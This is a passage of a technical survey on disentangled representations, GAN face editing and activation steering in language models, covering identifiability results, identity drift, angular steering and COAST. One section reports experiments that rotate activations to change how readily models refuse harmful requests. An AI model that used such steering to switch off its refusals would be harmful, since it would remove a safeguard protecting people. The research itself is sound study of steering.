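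As intended, the penalties mostly made the coordinates uncorrelated when the researchers sampled codes from the encoder's range. But people normally use the centre of that range as the representation, and for most methods the coordinates of these central codes became more correlated as the penalty grew. Uncorrelated coordinates would not have been enough for disentanglement anyway, since u₁ and u₂ in the rotation example are uncorrelated too.

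*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, with the same main result. It also found that the measures don't always agree on which models are disentangled. All these results show that the theorem's problem occurs in practice, but they come from VAEs trained on small images, so they don't show how often it occurs in language models.

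### Ways round the theorem

The theorem stops applying once a researcher has information, such as labels, that rules out the rotated axes. If two faces are labeled with the same age but different smiles, u₁ differs between them, so u₁ can't be age.

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models and found that 100 labelled images, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each data set, were enough to identify well-disentangled models. Using the labels during training worked even better. The labels could be coarse, with at most five values per factor, or partly random, with a 10% chance that any label was random. Labelling only two factors hurt results more than either of these, so they recommend labelling many factors roughly instead of a few precisely.

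Pairs of pictures can replace labels. Suppose two faces have the same smile but differ in age by one unit. Only one number differs in the true coordinates, but both differ in the rotated coordinates, u₁ by 0.71 and u₂ by −0.71. Anyone who knows that only one factor changed can reject the rotated coordinates, even without knowing which factor it was.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) formalized and proved this in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. With unlimited pairs of images, knowing how many factors changed in each pair is enough to disentangle them. The factors must be independent and continuous with the same distribution, and the process that generates the images must be smooth and reversible. The pairs must also vary enough that, if two are chosen at random, each factor has some chance of being the only one that stays constant within both.

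In practice, the method doesn't require the number of changed factors. For each pair, it compares the encoder's outputs for the two pictures, coordinate by coordinate, and treats the coordinates that differ least as unchanged. Across more than 15,000 models and five data sets, this reliably gave disentangled representations, and even choosing the best model required no labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a general framework for determining which kinds of partial information guarantee disentanglement, and applies it to labels for only some factors, pairs that match on a factor, and pairs that a person has ranked by a factor.

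Another option is an *auxiliary variable*, something a researcher observes alongside the data, such as the time of a recording. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, train a classifier to tell real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs in which they have randomised the variable. Khemakhem and colleagues build the variable into a VAE. They assume that the factors are independent for each value of the variable, but that the factors' distributions change with the variable.

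For example, suppose age and smile both have variance 1 in one group of photographs, but age has variance 4 in another. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ in the second group is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the rotated coordinates are not independent there and can't be the true factors. If the groups differed only in average age, the covariance would be zero in both and the rotation would remain possible. This is why Khemakhem and colleagues need more than a shift in averages to rule out such mixtures. The guarantees also assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that neither method has a finite-sample guarantee, so the theorems don't establish how many examples a researcher needs.

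A researcher can also restrict the generator. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if the generator is linear and at most one factor is Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the factors up to order and scale. In the diamond, u₂ can take many values when u₁ is near its middle but only one when u₁ is at its maximum, so the rotated coordinates aren't independent. The transformation through percentiles would remove this dependence, but it isn't linear.

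StyleGAN's architecture restricts the generator more loosely. A rotated mixture of style parameters would scale several channels instead of one, so the architecture favours some axes over others, which may be why editing single channels works so well. No theorem guarantees that these axes match human attributes, and for some attributes no single channel gave clean control.

### Labelled and unlabelled directions

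Sorting examples into a contrast set is supervision, so the theorem doesn't forbid a clean steering vector.

A difference of means can change one attribute without changing another, even when every coordinate mixes the two. For example, suppose a GAN has the rotated code, and the older and younger faces in a contrast set differ by one unit of age but smile equally. The difference of means is then (0.71, −0.71). Adding it raises age by (0.71 + 0.71)/√2 = 1 and smile by (0.71 − 0.71)/√2 = 0. This example assumes a linear relation between codes and attributes. If the relation is curved, the right direction may differ from face to face. The labels also help only if the contrast set isn't confounded.

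The theorem is more relevant to principal components. If age and smile are independent and equally variable, every pair of perpendicular axes explains the variance equally well, and chance differences in the sample decide which pair the analysis returns. If the two attributes have a correlation of ρ, their covariance matrix is

[1 ρ; ρ 1],

whose eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 for any ρ other than zero. Principal component analysis then returns exactly the 45-degree axes. It finds a definite answer, but each component mixes the two attributes equally. A component that GANSpace found, which turned the head and also changed gender, is the kind of result one would expect.

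An editor can still look at what each component does and keep the useful ones. Locatello and colleagues argue that this inspection is also supervision, and that researchers should say so. The same applies when a language model labels SAE features.

SAEs are a less clear case, because training them to keep few features active could single out the right axes if the model's concepts were sparse. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that ordinary SAEs are not guaranteed to find those axes. A model may represent far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, and then no encoder can in general recover all of them from the activation. The learned features may mix several concepts, and steering with them would then have side effects.

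### Concepts from pairs of texts

Joshi and colleagues propose using pairs with language models. The two texts in a pair can differ in several concepts, not just the target. For example, two descriptions of spectacle frames may differ in colour, material and attractiveness, while both mention a round shape. Nobody has to label which concepts changed, as long as the set of changed concepts varies between pairs.

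They assume that an activation is a linear function of the concepts, Ac, where c lists the concepts and A is an unknown matrix. Subtracting the activations of the two texts cancels every concept that stayed the same:

δ = A_V Δc,

where Δc lists the changes in the concepts that vary somewhere in the data, and A_V contains their columns of A. This is easier than recovering all of c, because there can be far fewer varying concepts than concepts overall. A *sparse shift autoencoder* then learns an encoder r and a decoder q that

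minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² while keeping E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. It has to rebuild each difference using few concept changes. In practice they limit the total size of the entries instead of their number, because that is easier to optimise.

Joshi and colleagues prove that reconstruction alone, without the limit β, recovers the concept changes only up to an invertible linear mixture, so each decoder direction could change several concepts, like the 45-degree axes. With the limit, the method recovers one direction per varying concept, up to order and scale.

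For example, suppose only formality changes in a third of the pairs, only humour in another third, and both in the rest. The true description needs 1.33 non-zero numbers per pair on average. A description rotated by 45 degrees nearly always needs two, so the limit rules it out. If formality and humour changed together in every pair, both descriptions would need two numbers and the method couldn't distinguish them.

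The full conditions are as follows:

- Activations are linear in the concepts.
- No varying concept's direction is a combination of the others, so there can't be more varying concepts than dimensions.
- The changes in the data cover every possible direction of concept change.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays constant include changes in all the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

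Concepts may be correlated, and all but one may change in every pair. But a contrast set fails the last condition if two concepts always change together, as the request for a theory and the theory itself did in each of Xu and Sun's contrast sets. The proof also sets β to the true average number of changed concepts, which a researcher wouldn't normally know.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on several language data sets and models, and showed that it recovers concepts and predicts what the activation of a changed text should be. It outperformed ordinary SAEs in many settings, and also some steering methods that need labels. This is evidence that varied pairs can separate concepts in language models. However, the experiments used activations after the final layer, whereas steering is usually applied earlier, so the layers that follow can still produce side effects.

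### Do many steering vectors do the same thing?

Even when a steering vector is found with supervision, other vectors can fit the same evidence. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that for any steering vector, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions produce the same outputs.

Their main argument uses the *Jacobian* J, a matrix that gives the change in each output score for a small change in each number of the activation. For a steering vector v at strength α, the outputs are approximately

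o ≈ o₀ + αJv,

where o₀ is the output without steering. The *null space* of J is the set of vectors n for which Jn = 0. Adding such a vector changes nothing, since J(v + n) = Jv. If the null space contains any vector other than zero, its multiples give infinitely many alternatives to v.

The algebra is correct, but the argument requires a nonzero vector in the null space of J. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider a model with about 4,000 numbers per activation and 50,000 possible tokens. J then has 50,000 rows and about 4,000 columns, so it can have full rank, which would leave only the zero vector in the null space. Their stated assumptions allow this. They expect a much lower rank because they believe the outputs vary in relatively few dimensions, but they don't measure the null space. The vector n would also have to be in J's null space for every prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt.

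Directions with very weak effects are more plausible than directions with none, because an added vector stays in the residual stream up to the last layer unless the layers in between cancel it. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest counting a direction as null when its effect is below a small threshold, such as a ten-thousandth of the strongest direction's effect. This is an approximation. The formula with J is also approximate, since it holds only for small changes and steering vectors are often large.

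In their second argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath multiply all activations by an invertible matrix, then adjust the next layer's weights and the steering vector so that the outputs stay the same. But this gives a different model with a correspondingly different vector, not two vectors for one model. They acknowledge that only the null-space argument matters for a model whose weights are fixed.

### The orthogonal perturbation test

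The experiment used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. For each of formality, politeness and humour, v was the difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, and w was a random vector perpendicular to v. The models generated ten answers to each of 100 new prompts while steered with v and with v + w at strength 1. A formula based on marker words, sentence length and style scored each answer from 0 to 1.

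They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. With ten random choices of w, the results were:

| Model and trait | Cohen's d between v and v + w | Correlation between their scores | Effect of w alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 0.075 | 0.29 | 100.4% |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.092 | 0.41 | 100.6% |
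| Qwen, humour | 0.072 | 0.04 | 100.5% |
| Llama, formality | 0.096 | 0.19 | 96.8% |
| Llama, politeness | 0.085 | 0.35 | 100.4% |
| Llama, humour | 0.119 | 0.02 | 95.9% |

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that v and v + w are practically equivalent, but the last column suggests a different explanation. If w were in the null space, steering with w alone would do nothing. Instead, a random vector did about as well as the vector for politeness or humour. Random vectors are unlikely to make a model polite, formal and funny. More probably, the percentages compare raw scores, and neither vector changed those scores much.

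Two vectors that both do nothing would produce matching scores at every strength. To rule this out, the paper would have to show that v clearly changes the trait compared with no steering, but it reports no effect size for that comparison. In its formality test at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, the scores for v and v + w never differed by more than about 0.02, which the paper describes as less than 2.5%. If that is a percentage of the score, the scores were around 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, leaving little room for steering to raise them.

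Venkatesh and Kurapath chose the size of w so that v + w was about as long as v. But adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, so for v + w to be at most 5% longer than v, w can be at most about a third as long as v. Unless they also rescaled the sum, they tested a small change to v, which one would expect to have a small effect. They had also predicted a high correlation between the two sets of scores, but the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41.

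They call their scoring conservative because any difference it detects must be real. That helps in a study looking for differences, but they claim there are none, and a crude score makes this easier to confirm. They estimate that only 20% to 25% of a random w, measured by squared length, lies in the null space. They think the rest does affect the outputs, but incoherently, so that its effects on the trait average out. If so, v and v + w are not equivalent, because they give different outputs with similar trait scores.

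The experiment therefore doesn't establish that steering vectors have large invisible components. Venkatesh and Kurapath also list conditions that would make a vector identifiable, including independent traits, sparsity, and data from several environments. These are similar to the conditions that get around the theorem for images. They did not test these conditions, and they warn that some may not hold in practice. For example, formality and politeness may not be statistically independent.

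### The ambiguity that matters for side effects

Even a large null space couldn't explain side effects, because a component that changes no output can't make an answer less truthful or more hostile. Such a component would still matter to someone who wants to know which vector "represents" politeness, or who monitors activations with a reader, since the reader's score could change while the text stayed the same. But this holds only if the component affects none of the text that follows. The Jacobian here covers only the scores for the next token, so a component in its null space could still affect later tokens, whose positions can attend to the altered activation.

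A more serious ambiguity arises because researchers measure only some of the outputs. Suppose v raises politeness by 1 and leaves truthfulness unchanged, while v′ raises politeness by 1 and lowers truthfulness by 0.5. A politeness test can't distinguish them. If effects are linear, each trait measured removes at most one dimension along which vectors can differ undetected. With 4,096 numbers per activation, measuring politeness alone leaves 4,095 such dimensions, and measuring all 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues studied would still leave at least 4,029.

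Many of those differences may be harmless, and a given contrast set always has exactly one difference of means. But v and v′ can score equally well on the target, and only a test of truthfulness can distinguish them.

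## What else is lost as the edit gets stronger?

An edit can turn a face into someone else's even if it leaves the glasses, hair and background unchanged. This *identity drift* generally gets worse as the edit gets stronger. Projection protects age or glasses by subtracting their directions from the edit, but it can't protect identity this way because being a particular person isn't a yes-or-no attribute with a direction to subtract.

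### Measuring whether it is still the same person

To measure the drift, researchers pass the pictures from before and after an edit through a face-recognition network, which turns each face into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The network is trained to place embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart. The identity score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings from before and after the edit.

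Even harmless changes lower this score a little. To measure how much, *ConserveEdit* (2026) recompressed pictures, changed their brightness by 2% and shifted them by one pixel, then set a limit that 99% of these changes stayed within. For its face-recognition network, the limit was a similarity of 0.85. The limit depends on the network, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

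### Five units from the boundary

Shen and colleagues noticed what they call a distance effect in PGGAN. Their gender edit worked well near the boundary between male and female faces, but further from it the face no longer looked like the same person. They chose 5 units from the boundary as the limit, and showed the effect in pictures without computing identity scores.

The length of the code gives no warning. A typical code with 512 numbers has a length of √512, or about 22.6. Adding 5 units along a direction perpendicular to it gives

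√(512 + 25) ≈ 23.2.

Lengths vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a length of 23.2 is ordinary. But fewer than one random code in a million has a coordinate as large as 5 along the edit direction. The generator almost never receives such a code during training, so the discriminator almost never scores the resulting picture.

This explains why the picture may go wrong. The person can also change, because the discriminator in a GAN evaluates one picture at a time, so nothing in training penalises the generator for changing the person between one code and the next. Identity survives small edits because small moves in the code make small changes in the picture. When the edit targets gender, some of the identity loss is probably part of the intended change, since a face-recognition network relies on some of the same features that the edit has to change.

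Shen and colleagues add that if an edit continues far enough, faces turn into extreme examples of the attribute. The geometry accounts for this. Two random codes are nearly perpendicular, and after moving both by α along the same direction, their cosine similarity is about

α² / (512 + α²).

This is 0.83 at 50 units, where the shared direction outweighs most of the difference between the two codes, but only 0.05 at 5 units, where nearly all of the difference remains. The change of identity at 5 units therefore probably comes from how the generator responds to one very unusual coordinate.

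In StyleGAN, long ageing edits worked better on w codes than on z codes. The one-in-a-million calculation doesn't apply to w codes, because w has no prescribed distribution.

### Keeping the length constant

White found a related problem when blending one face gradually into another. On the straight line between two random codes of 100 numbers each, the code's length drops from about 10 at the ends to about 7 at the midpoint, since √(100 + 100)/2 ≈ 7.07. That is more than four standard deviations below the typical length, and the pictures from the middle of the line were visibly weaker.

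White's remedy was *spherical linear interpolation*, or slerp, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

slerp(q₁, q₂; μ) = [sin((1 − μ)θ) / sin θ] q₁ + [sin(μθ) / sin θ] q₂.

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two codes, θ is the angle between them, and μ runs from 0 to 1. When the codes are perpendicular, both weights are 0.71 at the midpoint, and the length stays at 10.

Blending two random codes with slerp keeps their coordinates typical as well as their length. If q₁ and q₂ are independent Gaussian codes, then 0.71(q₁ + q₂) also follows a standard Gaussian distribution. An attribute edit can keep the length constant and still make a code atypical, because it always rotates codes towards the same direction n. Rotating a perpendicular 512-number code towards n by only 12.5 degrees keeps its length at 22.6 but raises its coordinate along n to 4.9, a value that about one random code in a million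 exceeds.

### Editing a real photograph

When someone edits a real photograph, some of the pictured person's identity is lost before the edit begins, because the generator first has to reproduce the face from a code. StyleGAN's w codes can't reproduce every face accurately, so researchers often search W+, which has a separate code for each layer. This gives a closer copy of the photograph, but the same edits work less well on it.

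*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) traced this trade-off to how far a code lies from those used to train StyleGAN. The paper compared two encoders. The first was trained only to reproduce photographs accurately. The second, called e4e, was also trained to keep the codes for different layers similar to one another, and to make its codes hard for a discriminator to distinguish from genuine w codes. On average, the first encoder's layer codes lay 325 units from their common mean, compared with 20 for e4e's.

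Staying close to the usual codes made e4e's copies less accurate. On a measure of perceptual difference, e4e scored 0.23 for faces and the first encoder 0.17. But when 87 people picked the more realistic of two pictures, 56% preferred e4e's unedited copies of faces, and 86% preferred its faces after an edit. Most of the damage from an unusual code therefore appeared only after an edit. People were asked only about realism, so their answers don't show which encoder better preserved the person.

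Two standard automatic scores for realism gave opposite results for the edited faces. e4e did worse than the first encoder on one (81 against 62, where lower is better) and better on the other (44 against 49). Both scores compare whole collections of pictures. Tov and colleagues give the example of a method that copies every face perfectly but adds a convincing beard to all the men. Each picture would look real, but the collection would differ from the original and get a worse score.

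Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, get around the trade-off by changing the generator. They find the w code that comes closest to the photograph, then keep it fixed and briefly train StyleGAN until this code produces the right face. The whole process takes under three minutes per face. They compared it with e4e and with direct searches for a code in W and W+, using 1,000 celebrity photographs:

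| | Pivotal tuning | e4e | Search in W | Search in W+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity score without an edit | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Head rotation from the same pose edit | 14.9° | 14.6° | 15.0° | 11.2° |
| Identity score after a 5° rotation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Identity score after a 10° rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Identity score after smile, pose and age edits in sequence | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

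The same edit turned a W+ face by only 11 degrees instead of 15, so comparing rotations of equal size is fairer. On that comparison, W+ still preserved identity slightly better than W. In these figures, the weakness of W+ is that it responds less to edits, not that it loses more identity per degree. Pivotal tuning had the best identity scores throughout and responded about as strongly as W. Because e4e scored higher after a 5-degree rotation than with no edit, the first row may use a different reference picture from the others, so subtracting one row from another would be unsafe.

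Changing the generator also has side effects. When Roich and colleagues fitted one generator to 12 people, unrelated random faces developed flaws and changed identity. An extra training term that keeps other faces close to the original generator's output removed nearly all of these changes. *Expanding the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (Yin, Ghasedi and colleagues, 2022) leaves the generator as it is and passes it details taken directly from the photograph, so the code doesn't have to hold everything.

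### Drift over repeated edits

Edit strength still matters in the many current image editors that regenerate the whole picture from the original and a written instruction. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tested three text-guided methods on images of the retina, and all three lost more of the eye's identity as the edits got stronger. Even minor edits could lose a lot of identity without a matching gain in the requested change. For two of the methods, taking identity into account when choosing settings led to a lower strength, with little loss of realism or editing success.

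People also tend to make several edits in a row, and whatever one edit changes becomes part of the input to the next. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), facial similarity fell with each of four successive edits in all the models tested. The largest drop came at the first edit, when a generated picture replaced the real photograph. This drop resembles the loss from finding a GAN code for a photograph. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) also found that drift accumulates for most methods.

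*FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) reported that faces drifted more slowly in its editor than in OpenAI's gpt-image-1 or Runway's Gen-4. But *MTEdit* (2026) lists the FLUX series among the models whose pictures, after eight edits, had substantial changes that nobody had requested. Pictures from most of the systems it tested, including closed commercial ones, also lost visual quality over successive edits.

An image editor can follow every instruction and still gradually change what it should have preserved. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026), a model trained without a component for preserving identity made ten successive edits to a picture of a chef. The chef's appearance began to change at the first edit, and by the tenth the identity had shifted substantially. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes a change that is harder to notice, in which the areas that should have stayed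 the same gradually take on textures the generator tends to produce. Each new picture still looks realistic, so checking only whether the latest one looks good would miss the change. For several editors, a pixel-based score for those areas even improved from edit to edit while the picture became less faithful to the original.

### What a language model can lose

The nearest counterparts to a face's identity in a language model are fluency, knowledge and reasoning, because a change of behaviour should preserve them too. The parallel is loose, because an identity score compares the edited face with the original, while a knowledge test only checks whether answers are correct. A steered model can therefore keep its test score while writing quite differently from before. There may also be no single original to compare it with, since a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently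 each time.

The trade-off between copying and editing also has no direct counterpart in steering. A researcher gets a model's activations by running it, so steering at strength zero changes nothing, whereas a photograph has already lost some identity at strength zero.

The geometry carries over better. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that current Llama, Qwen and Gemma models normalise an activation before each component uses it. The models divide the activation by its root mean square, so a component responds to the activation's direction and hardly to its length. Suppose a steering vector is perpendicular to an activation and equally long. Normalisation then shrinks the original content to 1/√2, or 71%, of its usual size. If the vector is three times as long as the activation, only 32% is left. Strong steering can thus shrink everything else in the activation, even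 if the vector contains no unwanted attribute. Luo and colleagues found that steering vectors often have to be at least as long as the activation, so this is a realistic range.

The layer matters as well as the strength. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, steered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a difference of means that makes it stop thinking sooner. They gave 64 mathematics problems to the model and added the vector at different layers, each time at 10% of the average activation length. They also varied the strength in both directions and measured how closely it correlated with the length of the reasoning:

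| Layer (out of 28) | Accuracy at strength 10% | Correlation between strength and length |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 72% | |
| 6 | 14% | −0.63 |
| 18 | 56% | −0.82 |
| 24 | 72% | −0.24 |

Steering at layer 24 caused no loss of accuracy, but it also had little effect on the target. A W+ code similarly preserves a face partly because it responds less to edits. Steering at layer 6 lost more accuracy than steering at layer 18 and had less effect on the target, possibly because more layers compute with the altered activations after layer 6. Some of the lost accuracy also comes from the intended change itself, because a model that stops thinking too early may not have reached the answer yet. When an image edit targets gender, some of the change in identity may likewise be part of what was intended.

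### Rotating activations in a plane

Because the components respond mainly to direction, Vu and Nguyen replace addition with rotation. They compute a difference of means at each layer and choose the one most similar to the others as the first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, comes from the principal component of all these candidate directions, after removing the part that lies along b₁. The two axes span a plane. If p is the part of an activation h that lies in this plane, steering to an angle φ gives

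h' = h − p + |p| (cos φ · b₁ + sin φ · b₂).

The length of h stays the same, and so does the part of h outside the plane. If the model represented other behaviours perpendicular to the plane, their part of the activation would not change. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point partly along b₁.

Vu and Nguyen steered how readily six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. They rotated the activations through a full circle in 10-degree steps, testing the models at each step on six short benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With the adaptive version, accuracy mostly stayed near its normal level around the whole circle. The exception was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, which did worse on all the benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen suspect that another feature dominates in that part of the plane. The activations had the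 same length at every angle, so this is an example in a language model of how keeping length constant isn't enough to prevent side effects.

Without the adaptive rule, models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent at every angle, but the two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text. Although the prompts were in English, both also inserted refusals in other languages, mainly Chinese for the Qwen model and a variety for the Llama model. The adaptive rule brought perplexity back close to normal.

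A model can score lower on a benchmark without losing the ability to reason. In the mathematics test, the small Qwen model often found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format. A strict marking rule counted these answers as wrong, while a lenient rule that takes the last number in the text counted them as right.

Rotation in a fixed plane is also limited because it changes only the part of the activation that lies in that plane. If an activation has length 10 but its part in the plane has length 2, rotating that part all the way to the target direction b₁ gives the activation a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with b₁. The other 96% of the squared length is unchanged, which protects the model's abilities but can mean the edit has little effect on its target.

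### Choosing the least damaging shift

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the opposite end. They fix how closely the steered activation must align with the target direction, then look for the activation that satisfies this while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and d the target direction, all scaled to length 1. The problem is to

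minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to dᵀx = a and ‖x‖ = 1,

where a is the required alignment.

The expression above is the average squared change in the model's other features. Steering changes the activation's dot product with a feature direction f by fᵀ(x − h), so Σ is the average of ffᵀ over those features. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues instead use the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. The expression is then larger for a move along a direction in which ordinary activations have large components than for a move equally far along one in which their components are small.

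A two-dimensional example shows what this changes. Leave aside the condition on length, and suppose that a unit of movement along the first coordinate does four times as much squared damage as a unit along the second. Let the target direction be (0.8, 0.6) and the required shift along it be 1:

| Shift | Length | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60), straight along the target direction | 1.00 | 2.92 |
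| (0.38, 1.15), the least damaging | 1.22 | 1.92 |

Both shifts reach the required alignment. The second is longer but does a third less damage, because more of it lies along the coordinate where changes do less damage. If a shift of a given length did the same damage in every direction, the shortest shift would be best. With the length fixed, the best solution would then be slerp towards d, the same arc that White used for faces. The new method, COAST, starts from the slerp solution and reduces the damage step by step while keeping the length and the alignment fixed. It slows text generation by 1% to 4%.

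With the substitute for Σ, a behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary text, such as refusing a dangerous request, contributes little to the average, so the method may penalise disturbing it only lightly. Nguyen and colleagues allow for other weightings and for text from a particular field, but the user must then know in advance which behaviours to protect.

They tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the same kind of target and the same six benchmarks as Vu and Nguyen. Plain addition could steer effectively, but it greatly reduced accuracy. At equal steering success, COAST was up to 20 points more accurate. Angular Steering preserved accuracy but steered much less effectively, as expected from a fixed plane.

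The comparison with slerp was much closer. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over all steering strengths:

| Model | Six benchmarks, slerp | Six benchmarks, COAST | Mathematics only, slerp | Mathematics only, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 60.1 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 66.0 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 71.9 | 72.2 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 71.4 | 71.4 | 61.7 | 62.0 |

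COAST also steered slightly better than slerp in three of the four models. Its lead in mathematics is consistent, but each benchmark has only 100 questions, and small losses elsewhere cancel much of the gain. So most of the advantage over plain addition seems to come from the rotation, which keeps the length constant and turns each activation only as far as the required alignment. Weighting the directions by Σ adds little. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes falls behind because its steps are too large. But even a perfect solution would only minimise their measure of damage, which does not necessarily maximise accuracy.

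To show that the measure matters, they plotted it against accuracy for the Qwen model and found correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the points come from two methods at different strengths. Stronger steering raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so almost any quantity that grows with strength would produce a similar correlation. A better test would compare shifts that have the same effect on the target but different damage scores.

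Jayabahu and Adeleke trained small additions to their model's weights to make it stop thinking sooner without a steering vector. One objective rewarded only movement along the vector's direction. With the strongest version of this objective, the model wrote 43% *more* and its accuracy fell to 57%. The other objective required the whole activation to match the steered one, including the parts perpendicular to the vector. This cut thinking by about a quarter on five new benchmarks and kept accuracy within about two points.

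For each unit of movement along the vector, the first kind of training caused at least 5.2 units of movement in other directions, and the second kind at most 3.7. Versions with more of this drift also tended to do more damage. Jayabahu and Adeleke tried to fix the first kind by adding a penalty for drift to its objective, but the penalty also suppressed movement along the vector, so they could not establish whether drift had caused the damage.

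## Does the same direction do the same thing to every input?

Most of the edits so far add the same direction, called a *global* direction, to every code or activation. A global direction works equally well everywhere only if the attribute's score rises at the same rate from every starting point. If the rate varies, an editor can compute a *local* direction at each input, usually the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest.

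For example, suppose an attribute's score is the product of two numbers in the code, z₁z₂. Raising z₁ by one unit changes the score by z₂, so a code with z₂ = 2 gains two points and a code with z₂ = −1 loses one. If z₂ averages 0.5, a one-unit step along the global direction (1, 0) raises the score by 0.5 on average but lowers it for every code whose z₂ is negative. The gradient, (z₂, z₁), differs from code to code and always points toward a higher score.

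### A direction for each face

Han, Yang and Fu (2021), in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, worked in StyleGAN's w codes, where ageing a face added glasses even after projection. They compute a local direction with a network H that recognises attribute X in the finished picture. If G is the generator, the direction at code w is

d_X(w) = ∇H(G(w)) / ‖∇H(G(w))‖,

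with the sign reversed to remove the attribute. Unlike a classifier trained on codes, this gradient measures how a small edit changes the attribute in the picture.

They then mix the local direction with InterFaceGAN's global direction d_X:

d̂_X(w) = λd_X + (1 − λ)d_X(w).

To change attribute A while protecting attribute B, they subtract the projection of d̂_A onto d̂_B, as Shen and colleagues did, but with a separate λ for each attribute. They move the code by 0.1, recompute everything at the new code, and repeat. When they kept the first direction throughout an ageing edit, the result was clearly worse, as expected, because a gradient is accurate only near the code where it was computed.

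To compare mixtures, they edited faces by up to 20 steps. At each step they recorded how many faces had acquired the target attribute and how many had kept the protected one. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect method. These are averages over pairs drawn from expression, age, gender and glasses:

| Direction for the target | Direction for the protected attribute | Area under the curve |
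|---|---|---|
| Global | Global | 0.866 |
| Global | Local | 0.900 |
| Three quarters global | Local | 0.903 |
| Local | Global | 0.830 |
| Local | Local | 0.839 |

Nearly all the improvement came from using a local direction for the protected attribute. A purely local direction for the target made things worse, and Han and colleagues explain that a global direction is less noisy because it combines information from many faces. So the global direction was good enough to produce an attribute, but not to identify which part of the edit would disturb another attribute in a particular face.

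If we read the area as the average share of faces that keep the protected attribute, unwanted changes fell from about 13% to 10%. In a user study, 100 participants were satisfied with 70% of the edits, compared with 62% for InterFaceGAN. The gap was larger for changing gender while keeping the expression (76% against 52%). Like InterFaceGAN, the method protects only the attributes an editor lists. Each attribute also needs a yes-or-no classifier, which rules out hair colour, for example.

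### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure systematically how the effect of a steering vector varies from prompt to prompt. They computed differences of means for 40 datasets, most of them about a single behaviour, in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion. Every question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. For each question they calculated

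m = (raw score of the answer with the behaviour) − (raw score of the other answer)

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. They call its slope the *steerability*. If the slope is negative, the vector pushes the model away from the target on that question. In several datasets this happened on almost half of the questions.

An average can hide differences between inputs. If 70 prompts gain two points and 30 lose one, the average gain is 1.1 points and the vector looks successful. If the effects follow a bell curve, a third of them are negative when the average is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. Side effects can also cancel out in the average. If a vector makes half of the answers more truthful and the other half less truthful by the same amount, its average side effect is zero.

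Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of this kind in the same Llama model. They tried seven ways of writing the contrast prompts, and all seven had a positive average effect. Yet steering shifted the model away from the target on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures include any shift away from the target, however small, not only answers that flipped.

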